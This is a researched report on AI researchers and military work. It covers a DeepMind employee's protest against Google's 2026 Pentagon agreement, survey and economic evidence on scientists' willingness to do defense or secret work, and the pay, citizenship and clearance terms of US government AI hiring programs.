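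Dean suggested writing to Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, but none of them replied. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, Turner widened his campaign to military AI. He posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel urging colleagues to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He then wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an agreement without limits.

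Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he approached Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. On stage, Russell called the Pentagon's behavior an "extortion racket", and his organization promised to poll its members about making a statement. By Turner's account, it never held the poll or issued a statement. An organizer told him there was too little time, and later that Anthropic had already made its position clear.

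In March Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Two people familiar with the negotiations told The New York Times that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven in 2018. A former official said the brief had added to their concern. Turner had recruited Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind signers, so he may have helped delay the agreement.

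Turner used his vacation to write a 25-page counterproposal. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and profiling of the general public, but allowed uses such as missile defense. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would examine each contract. Pichai could overrule the body, but AI staff would read about any such decision in a yearly report. Over lunch, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their assistants liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

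Turner learned of the signing late at night from a group chat. He had expected to stay a few more months if Google refused, but found he could no longer do the work. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account. Researchers who leave a leading AI laboratory usually get a large bonus for joining another, so he gave up a good deal of money, and neither pay nor ambition easily explains his decision.

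Turner's judgments of other people are less certain than his account of his own actions. Google obtained no binding limits, so he infers that Dean never threatened to resign. But Dean might have made the threat in private and failed. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms even if Google had adopted them, so at best, his plan would have led Google to walk away.

### Why Sofia Liguori left, and why others stayed

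Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her calling DeepMind "a dream company", where she could sit close to working scientists. She started to doubt her place there when she learned about Project Nimbus. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she said she had watched the war in Gaza while caring for her first child, and kept thinking that her company was complicit.

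Nobody had asked Liguori to work on a weapon, but she came to think that useful projects like hers gave Google a good reputation that made the military work easier to accept. She and other employees tried to talk to executives, without success. The day after Google signed with the Pentagon, she stopped working, using sick leave and vacation days. She resigned nearly six months later.

By then Liguori objected to much more than the contract. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in the present state of society would "definitely be a net evil", and she told Ette Media that "no good can be done" inside such companies. Better contract terms would probably not have kept her, though Turner might have stayed if Google had won binding limits.

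Turner gives several reasons his colleagues stayed. Through March, senior managers assured staff that the leadership shared their concerns and would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Anyone who believed this had no reason to threaten to leave. After the signing, people could tell themselves that they would have more influence over the next decision if they stayed. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration also held back senior people.

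Threatening to resign as a group is also hard. Each member has to trust the others to go through with it, and the company can break up the group by offering a few of them large bonuses. Turner had feared this from the start, which was partly why he relied on one man. Other employees never faced the choice because they had not heard about the contract. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues did not even know about the letter.

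### The case for signing

Google's managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the American military and would continue to. Their reasons go beyond money. Hassabis has argued that AI companies must work with governments so that democratic values prevail over authoritarian ones. Turner accepts, for the sake of argument, that democracies might lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, but replies that Google could still have offered the Pentagon some uses and refused others.

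Hassabis also had a reason to prefer personal influence to formal rules. He had once tried to put DeepMind under a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that mutual trust and taking part in decisions would work better. Google's recent withdrawal from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, is some evidence for his view. But reviewers can only stop a project if they know its purpose, and the April agreement does not require the Pentagon to tell Google what it uses Gemini for.

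The views of supportive employees are much harder to find. Press reports quote almost none, and people who approve of a contract have no reason to sign a protest letter or resign. We can't count the majority of Google's staff who did not sign as supporters, because many knew nothing about the agreement and others may have been afraid. The best guide is what people in similar positions have said elsewhere. When Microsoft employees objected to an Army contract in 2019, their chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Livermore's weapons designers had made a similar argument.

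An engineer who accepts this argument need not approve of every military operation. Armed forces also use AI for translation, supply planning and defense against hackers, and an engineer may think soldiers should have the best tools for such work. Another reason to take part is the replacement argument, that refusing achieves nothing because someone else will do the work. xAI had already agreed to do it.

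The argument from democracy is strongest when elected representatives have decided what the military may do. Chatham House points out that companies and officials are settling the most important questions about military AI in contract negotiations. An employee who respects democratic government could therefore support the contract because officials should make these decisions, or oppose it because Congress has not yet made them.

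### Why the outcomes differed

Employees and reporters have offered several explanations, which rest on very different evidence.

| Explanation | What is on record | What is opinion or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Curbs on internal communication | In 2019 Google told staff to avoid disruptive political debate at work | A former engineer says that Google closed mailing lists and an internal social network because of Maven, and that organizing is now harder |
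| Layoffs | Google's parent company announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 | The same engineer thinks layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining power |
| Automation | Google and its rivals use AI to write code | She and a DeepMind researcher think companies now need their engineers less |
| Rivals had already signed | OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms before Google did | Google might have refused if they had refused |
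| Government pressure | The Pentagon set a deadline and penalized Anthropic | Turner thinks fear of similar treatment influenced Google |
| Secrecy about the deal | The management memo did not acknowledge the agreement, according to the DeepMind researcher | More people would have protested if Google had announced it |
| Fewer signers | About 4,000 people signed in 2018 and about 1,000 in 2026 | Google would have given way to a larger protest |

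The share of employees who signed fell even more steeply than the number of signatures, from nearly 5 percent in 2018 to roughly half of 1 percent in 2026, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to more than 180,000 by the end of 2024. But the 2018 organizers had weeks to collect names while the contract was already running. In 2026 only about 600 people had signed when Google made its decision, and the other 400 signed too late to affect it.

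Laura Nolan, the former engineer in the table, resigned over Maven. She is a good witness to how employees organized in 2018, but she had left Google before most of the later changes took effect. Turner's experience suggests that the curbs slowed organizing but didn't prevent it. He believed Google disapproved of recruiting through large internal channels, so he wrote individually to people who had hearted his message. He still found 250 signers very quickly. The 2024 firings probably discouraged people too, although they were for sit-ins rather than for signing a letter.

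Layoffs and automation don't explain the pattern of protest very well. If employees kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, the people with the best outside options should have resisted most. DeepMind researchers did organize much of the protest, but few of them resigned, although other laboratories would have hired them. Automation might make ordinary programmers easier to replace without much affecting the few researchers Google most wanted to keep. Alphabet's shares fell around 5 percent when Hassabis stepped back and Dean left. Investors may have been reacting to either man or to something else, but the fall suggests that senior researchers still mattered a great deal to the company.

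Secrecy clearly kept some people from protesting, but Google had also kept Maven quiet, and opponents in 2026 knew enough to object before Google signed. OpenAI's experience is a better test of whether publicity matters. It announced its agreement, faced a public backlash from customers as well as staff, and went back to renegotiate. Google announced nothing to its employees and attracted less attention, although legal experts thought its terms were weaker. Publicity might therefore have won Google's employees some changes to the wording, but even OpenAI did not cancel its agreement.

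Government pressure is the best-documented difference. No official threatened to cut Google off in 2018, and the company gave up a small contract. By April 2026 its managers had seen what happened to Anthropic. Google also sold a great deal to the government and was fighting it in antitrust cases, as Turner warned his managers in a memo. No executive has publicly said that these risks decided the matter, so that explanation remains an inference. Refusal was still possible, since Anthropic refused under a direct threat and accepted the consequences.

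The rivals' agreements made the pressure harder to resist. If all four developers had held out, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or do without their models. After OpenAI and xAI accepted, Google could expect to lose business if it refused, without denying the military anything. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms by early May, but it is unclear whether this influenced Google's decision. Pentagon officials were also wary of Google after the employees' victory over Maven in 2018, which may have made its managers keener to look reliable and the employees' task harder in 2026.

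The work itself also differed. Maven required Google engineers to adapt software to drone footage, so they could refuse a specific task, as the nine engineers did with the air gap. Gemini is a general-purpose model that Google was building anyway for ordinary customers, and an engineer who improves its reasoning improves it for the Pentagon too. The anonymous DeepMind researcher complained that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. To avoid contributing to military use, someone in that position would have to stop working on Gemini altogether.

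Employees also can't count on another discovery like the one in 2018. Managers assured Turner that the Pentagon would send requests to the model but not receive the model itself. But he thinks the military will run it on isolated computers that Google cannot monitor, which would be normal for classified work. If he is right, Google's engineers will not know whether anyone has used Gemini to choose a target.

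Staff could still win some disputes. After Liguori resigned, DeepMind employees checked their contracts and found that many had promised never to criticize the company, even after leaving. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes their growing frustration. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said it did not apply the rule to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires. Researchers are still asking Google to change the old contracts.

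## What do surveys and experiments show about researchers' motives?

The petitions at Google don't show what the employees who did not sign thought. Surveys can reach such people, and several research groups began conducting them after the protests over Project Maven. Economists have studied motives by comparing the pay employers offer for work that people like and for work that they dislike.

### Would AI professionals work for the Pentagon?

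*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and just under a quarter negative.

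Both halves of the title are answers respondents wrote when asked for the most convincing reason to take or refuse such work. In these written answers, about 65 percent gave doing good, often for the country, as a reason to take it, and 40 percent mentioned research and funding. But when they chose from a list, they picked interesting problems most often, then access to unique resources, and just under half picked civic duty. People may think of doing good first but find the research more compelling when reminded of it. The list may also have offered too few ways of doing good. How a question is asked can therefore determine whether patriotism or curiosity appears to be the stronger motive.

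Civic duty was also the only listed benefit for which Aiken and colleagues found no clear difference between people with positive and negative views. A sense of duty may therefore not separate the two groups, though only 17 people in this comparison had negative views.

The most common reason for refusing was fear of doing harm, which 59 percent gave in their own words. Respondents who already felt positive about the work complained about more practical matters, such as underfunded projects and the need for a security clearance. Only one of the 17 negative respondents chose clearances as a drawback.

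Among the positive respondents, 40 percent said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to work for the Pentagon, compared with only 9 percent of the negative ones. These answers suggest that such a threat would mostly motivate people who were already willing. But Hans Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project only after the Korean War began, so a real emergency may persuade some people who say a hypothetical one would not.

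In an experiment within the survey, Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each of 118 people one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. When the contract was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on it, compared with 81 percent for a similar project with allies. Only 42 percent would work on augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat. People were also less willing to improve the Pentagon's office administration than to help with disaster relief, so they were not only avoiding combat work.

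Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the contrast between relief and combat probably reflects differences between the projects, not between the people who read about them. The size of the contrast is uncertain because only 19 people read about the American headsets. For that description, the usual formula gives a range of about 20 to 64 percent for the true figure.

Most respondents also said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research, meaning research with no particular application in view. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, think this label gives researchers "moral wiggle room". They searched 7,187 Pentagon calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023. One program required its "blue sky" research to relate to long-term national security needs. Another offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield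 Things". These documents show what the Pentagon hoped to get from basic research, but not that the researchers who applied were deceiving themselves, since some may have understood the purpose and approved of it.

### Other surveys, including one from 2026

RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, surveyed software engineers and other technical staff for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. According to Executive Gov (2022), a trade news site, at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against attack.

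RAND also surveyed engineers at defense companies. Executive Gov reports that almost 20 percent of them had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents. Military service may make people more comfortable with defense work, but people who already liked the military may also have been more likely to enlist.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked whether *other* researchers should work on military projects, so the answers are closer to moral judgments than to career choices. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

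These researchers were less worried about a rival than the public was. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated the importance of managing the risks of US-China competition at 1.8, while the American public rated it at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the survey's wording may explain part of the gap, because someone could think the risk is real but doubt that governments and companies could manage it. Researchers working in the United States also trusted the US military less than the public did, with a score of 0.7 compared with 1.6.

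All three surveys are now dated, because they took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before chatbots made AI researchers so valuable. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) still found little research, beyond individual cases, on whether ethical concerns keep AI companies from working with the Pentagon.

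A newer survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. On average, they ranked pay as the most important of six considerations and ethics as the least important. Among those in their final year or just out of university, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their work and 30 percent were concerned.

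The same people guessed that only 17 percent of their field shared that concern. If objectors generally underestimate how many others agree with them, fewer will think a petition is worth starting.

Abdalla and colleagues also told respondents when they had applied to a company involved in something they had said worried them. Only 55 percent of these people said they were now less likely to apply there. Some said it would depend on the team, and many used the replacement argument. One said they "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Answers from people who think they have so few other options are weak evidence of what they would do with several offers.

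| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Response rate | What they said about military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | 17% | 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | 160 AI professionals at American companies | 4% | 38% felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI |
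| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff | 1.1% | 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 129 computer science students and recent graduates | Unknown, because the invitation was open | 48% had no concern about military use of their work |

### How far to trust the percentages

When only 4 percent of people answer a survey, a small difference in who replies can change the result a great deal. If people with negative views were half as likely as everyone else to answer CSET's survey, the 24 negative replies in every 100 would represent 48 people, while the other 76 would represent 76. The true share of negative views would then be 39 percent (48 out of 124). If people with negative views were instead twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 14 percent.

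Aiken and colleagues looked for signs of this problem. When they removed the references to defense and security from some invitations, the response rate hardly changed, so the topic probably wasn't what put people off. Respondents and invitees were also similar in location and employer size. But the researchers could not compare the two groups' opinions, and they call their results a first step. The number of responses is also slightly uncertain, because CSET later reported 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 percent.

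RAND had a harder time getting replies. In his recruitment plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, Ryseff aimed for about 5,000 completed surveys from ten groups, including 500 employees each at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He planned to buy contact lists and advertise on sites such as LinkedIn. People who click on an advertisement for a survey about AI and the military probably have stronger opinions than those who ignore it. Two Pentagon offices paid for the study, according to its data protection plan, so some people who distrusted the Pentagon may have stayed away.

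Hypothetical questions cause a different problem, because people can say they would resign without having to do it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Few Google employees resigned over Maven or the 2026 agreement. These cases are not fully comparable to the survey question, since neither contract was plainly for autonomous weapons. But Aiken and colleagues note that 80 percent of Zhang's respondents worked in academia, where few employers would ever force that choice.

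In CSET's experiment, where the imagined projects were milder, resigning was one of the least popular responses. People who disliked a project mostly said they would avoid working on it or tell a superior about their concerns. These responses are closer to what most objectors at Google did.

CSET's comparison of its survey with RAND's describes willingness to work on a project as a measure of behavior, and comfort with a use of AI as a measure of attitude. Willingness is closer to behavior, but respondents are still only saying what they would do. The differences between their answers about different uses are more reliable than the overall levels of willingness or comfort. Respondents in every survey may exaggerate their principles, but that would not easily explain why they object so much more to lethal uses than to logistics or disaster relief.

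### What scientists pay to publish

Secret work usually means giving up publication. In CSET's survey, more people said they would be more willing to work for the Pentagon if the work had a humanitarian purpose or was basic research than if publishing rules were looser. Job offers can show whether scientists accept lower pay so they can publish.

Comparing the salaries of people who publish with those of people who don't can be misleading, because employers who allow publishing may also attract better scientists. For example, a strong candidate might have offers of $120,000 and $118,000 from companies that allow publishing and $130,000 from one that doesn't, while a weaker candidate has one offer of $86,000 with publishing and offers of $90,000 and $92,000 without. The offers with publishing average $108,000 and those without average $104,000, so publishing seems to raise pay, even though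 each candidate would earn more by giving it up.

The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he collected 164 job offers to 66 biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral posts and had at least two offers each. He recorded whether each employer allowed publishing, how strongly the employer encouraged it, and whether the biologist could continue earlier research. When Stern compared each person's own offers, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out university jobs. This pattern did not appear when he compared all the offers together.

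The method assumes that employers made all the offers equally seriously, and that the jobs did not differ in other important ways that Stern did not record. *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides by Williams (2015), goes through Stern's checks. Accepted offers looked much like rejected ones, and people with several offers resembled people with one. Still, the study covered only 66 young biologists, and their job market was very different from the one for AI researchers today.

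We also can't tell from the pay gap why the researchers wanted to publish. Some may have enjoyed it, while others may have needed papers to get a better job later. A secret laboratory could offer a secure job to make up for the lost career prospects, as Livermore did, but that would not satisfy someone who wanted the whole field to read their work.

Later research found that scientists differ greatly in how much they care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

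This changes what a publication ban would cost. Suppose 300 suitable researchers would work for $200,000 a year if they could publish. A hundred of them would accept a ban without extra pay, a hundred would want 10 percent more, and a hundred would want 30 percent more. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cost grows if the employer pays everyone the same:

| Researchers needed | Raise needed for each | Extra cost per year |
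|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None |
| 200 | $20,000 | $4 million |
| 300 | $60,000 | $18 million |

The average researcher in this example wants about 13 percent more pay, but what the employer has to pay depends on the most reluctant person it needs to hire. A small secret project could avoid this cost by choosing people who don't care about publishing, but a crash program that needed nearly everyone in the field could not.

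Even a small secret project may struggle to recruit the best scientists if they can't publish. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies with different publishing rules. Some saw publishing as a burden, but more able scientists tended to care more about it and so wanted more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach conclude that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. However, the survey asked about imagined jobs. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the world's best physicists without offering publication, though it could offer them the chance to help in a wartime emergency and to work with each other.

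Scientists may also want extra pay for giving up control over what they work on. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, who took Stern's finding as their starting point. In their model, a university lets scientists choose their own approach and pays them *R*, the wage they could earn elsewhere. A company tells them what to do and has to pay

*R* + (1 − α)*z*

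where α is the chance that a scientist would have chosen the company's approach anyway, and *z* is the extra pay they want for following one they would not have chosen. If *R* is $150,000 and *z* is $60,000, a company whose scientists agree with it three-quarters of the time must pay $165,000. If they agree only a quarter of the time, it must pay $195,000. On this reasoning, a secret program could recruit cheaply while its problems were ones that scientists would have picked for themselves, and would have to pay more as the work became routine.

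Other evidence limits how widely Stern's result applies. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that university scientists doing basic research start on lower pay than those doing applied research, but their pay then rises faster. In industry, the two groups earn about the same. Companies therefore do not seem to pay less for basic research itself, although doing basic research is not the same as being free to publish it.

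Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The best-paid 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, describes this as a shift from open science toward proprietary innovation.

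Many AI researchers have thus already accepted less openness. We cannot infer from this how much extra pay they would want in exchange for secrecy, because companies also offer computing power and capable colleagues. But it makes restrictions on publication less of an obstacle for a government that wants to recruit them, and makes pay a greater obstacle.

### Pay for work that people think is wrong

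In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, the economists Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) used surveys, employment records and laboratory experiments to study whether employers must pay more for work that people find immoral. In the records, jobs that people considered more immoral paid better. Other factors, such as longer hours, could have caused that difference, but immoral work also led to higher wages in the laboratory, where the economists could control the conditions.

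They also measured how reluctant each person was to act immorally. The least reluctant were more likely to end up doing immoral work in the laboratory and were less opposed to working for real companies and industries that people regard as immoral. When Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered the study, they warned that this sorting could harm society by putting the least scrupulous people in the jobs that can do the most damage.

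In the published version, Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly wanted to avoid taking part in immoral work, and were less concerned with changing its consequences. The replacement argument should not persuade scientists who feel the same way, because they may accept that someone else will do the work and still refuse it, as Norbert Wiener did with his wartime paper. The students who used the argument had already applied to the company, and may have been looking for a reason to carry on.

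The economist Jeffrey Carpenter and co-authors set up a laboratory labor market in which firms offering riskier work had to pay significantly more. When workers could move between firms, those who minded risk less went to the riskier ones, and the pay premium fell. The premium for morally doubtful work could fall in the same way if people know what the work is and can leave. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making, and residents of Soviet closed cities needed permission to move away, so neither group could sort themselves in this way.

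Experiments like these usually rely on students or people recruited online, who take part briefly for small sums. The general pattern probably applies to scientists too, with those who dislike harmful work least accepting it for less money. The size of the premium is much less likely to carry over. A physicist may have spent ten years training for a field with only a few employers, and may care about the problem itself far more than participants care about a laboratory task.

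People also disagree about which work is "immoral". Many weapons designers at Livermore thought they were preventing a war. If such people accept a job that others condemn, that doesn't show they have fewer scruples. An employer that only raised salaries would attract both people who believe the work is right and people who don't care, and could not easily tell them apart.

### What surveys and experiments cannot reach

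The surveys and the economic studies both suggest that only a minority of researchers would refuse all military or secret work, and that researchers' principles and the pay they would accept vary too widely for a government to rely on a profile of a typical scientist. The purpose of the work, interesting problems, and pay all matter a great deal to many of them.

Survey answers also depend on people knowing what job they are considering. CSET's respondents knew whether they were being asked about weather forecasts or combat headsets, but a secret program may withhold that information. Even in ordinary companies, only 17 percent of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was paying for their projects.

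A recruit who is unsure what the work is for has to rely on someone's word, and it is unclear whose word researchers would accept. More than three-quarters of CSET's respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US military. However, according to RAND's key findings, reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, tech workers had little trust even in their own leaders.

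A survey of people who have not yet joined also cannot show how the work would change them. RAND reached engineers at defense companies, but it asked which uses of AI they were comfortable with and did not ask what they had agreed to do over the years. The survey of Russian scientists about working for hostile states left out the warhead institutes because the team could not get into them.

Researchers can follow people's careers over time when the work is open. Roach and Sauermann (2022) tracked 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into industry jobs, and found that some able people took lower pay at startups because they liked working in them. A secret laboratory could refuse such a study, and if it agreed, its security officers would probably decide what the people running the study could publish.

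## Whom could a government AI project recruit today, and on what terms?

Surveys about government work mostly concern hypothetical jobs, but since December 2025 the US government has been offering AI engineers real ones, with published salaries and conditions. Although neither of its two main hiring programs advertises secret work on training frontier AI, their terms suggest what such a project would have to change to attract leading researchers.

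### What exists in public

The Genesis Mission funds scientific research that uses AI. The Energy Department, which also owns the weapons laboratories, runs it. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the mission described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The mission's fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

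Those applications show that researchers want government money for science, but not that they would accept secrecy. The mission also has a military side, because the president directed the Energy Secretary in a June 2026 memorandum to use it to develop AI for national security.

The US Tech Force hires technologists directly into government for up to two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring policy, started it in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people a year. Most are early in their careers, and they modernize old computer systems and help agencies adopt AI. OPM wanted the first 1,000 by the end of March, but FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that only 10 had started work in May, about 60 by June and about 500 by 17 November.

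That is half the target, but it is more than earlier programs managed. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* says that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year and the US Digital Corps hired 70 in 2024. The officials quoted by FedScoop blame the shortfall on slow paperwork and the hiring preference for veterans, so it is poor evidence that engineers don't want the jobs.

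In June 2026 OPM and the Pentagon added War Force, a branch of Tech Force for military work. In OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, describes it as "a call to action for patriotic forward-deployed engineers". Recruits work alongside military units, installing and maintaining software that includes frontier AI. The job would suit someone who wants to see soldiers use AI, but it offers little to a researcher who wants to train a new model.

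The military relies on companies for its AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says eight AI companies agreed in May to let the Pentagon use their technology on its classified networks. The researchers who built these models need no clearance. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a closer arrangement between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA), in which cleared AI specialists test commercial frontier models and make them more secure. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but their dispute has not ended all cooperation.

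The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, though it sounds like a secret laboratory. Trump announced it in October and chose four officials to lead it, including Michael and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and has no budget or legal powers of its own, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A task force under Clayton has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In September Trump had also suggested an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, a branch of the military, but that was only an idea.

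### Is there a secret project to train frontier AI?

None of the public documents behind these programs describes a secret state project to train frontier AI. The June memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closest. It allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products do not meet their security or mission needs. It also calls for a plan to build high-security computing facilities and directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers. The memorandum does not create a state project, but one could use all of these provisions.

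The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. The government hid the Manhattan Project for years, so a lack of public documents does not prove that no secret project exists. Staffing one quietly would still be difficult, because rivals and reporters would probably notice if dozens of well-known researchers left their companies at once. A sudden silence in the journals would reveal less than Oppenheimer feared in 1943, because AI companies already publish less.

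In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. The commission wanted to give AI and cloud companies long government contracts, so its proposal did not depend on a state laboratory. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Private companies were already leading that race when he said this.

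### Pay

War Force engineers earn between $125,776 and $197,200 a year, according to MeriTalk, and Tech Force pays about the same. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's average cost per worker at $107,000 a month. Anthropic therefore spends more on an average employee in two months than War Force pays its best-paid engineers in a year.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's figure includes benefits, payroll taxes and shares. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, attributes $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion to shares. Without shares, each of the 5,300 employees still cost about $450,000 a year, more than twice the top War Force salary. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These averages cover all staff, and the researchers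 a government would most want probably earn much more.

Anthropic's employees also hold shares they received earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that at the price set for the company's stock market listing in November, employee options and stock units were worth $43.9 million per worker. That figure overstates what a typical employee owns because people must pay to turn options into shares, early employees usually hold far more than recent ones, and some of the options may belong to people who have left.

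Wealth on this scale could help government recruitment as well as hurt it. Somebody with $20 million can afford to work for $190,000, and may find public service more attractive than another bonus. But employees usually receive their shares over several years, and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave. Federal employees also cannot take outside pay or make decisions that would benefit them financially. A researcher who owned millions of dollars of Anthropic stock would almost certainly have a conflict of interest if they helped the government build a rival model or choose between Anthropic and Google.

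Tech Force tries to soften these rules for people from its partner companies, which include OpenAI, Google and Meta. They must resign or take unpaid leave, but OPM expects them to keep their unvested shares. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies and government ethics officers may have to decide case by case, and that the answer could change as a person's projects change. This uncertainty matters most for senior people, who have the most to lose.

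The United States could afford to pay much more. At Anthropic's average pay of about $1.3 million a year, 1,000 researchers would cost $1.3 billion, roughly a quarter of what agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. The obstacles are the legal limit on federal salaries and the politics of paying an engineer three times as much as the President. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* recommends that Congress exempt national security AI jobs from the limit, as it has done before when the market required it. The government could also use contractors, which already run Los Alamos and Livermore and are not bound by the federal pay scale.

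Even if a government AI project matched company salaries, it would not offer a stake in a company whose value might rise tenfold, an incentive Oppenheimer never had to compete with when he recruited for the Manhattan Project.

### Citizenship and clearances

War Force accepts only US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Good figures on the citizenship of leading AI researchers are scarce. The closest substitute is a count by the think tank MacroPolo of where researchers with papers at a major 2022 AI conference had studied. Of the leading researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many of those who studied abroad have since become American citizens, and the count is now four years old. The exact number of people a citizens-only rule would exclude is therefore uncertain, but it is probably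 large.

The Manhattan Project was more flexible about citizenship. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor in 1942, and Joseph Rotblat worked at Los Alamos as a Polish citizen. Officials who oppose such exceptions today could point to Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, but the project's Soviet spies also included Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

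A clearance usually takes two to six months, but it can take longer if investigators find complications such as foreign business ties, which may be common in a field with so many immigrants. Ordinary federal hiring takes about another hundred days, although Tech Force uses a faster route. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the long wait may have led some finalists in the government's Presidential Management Fellows program to go elsewhere. About half the finalists in the ten years before the program closed in 2025 never got a federal job.

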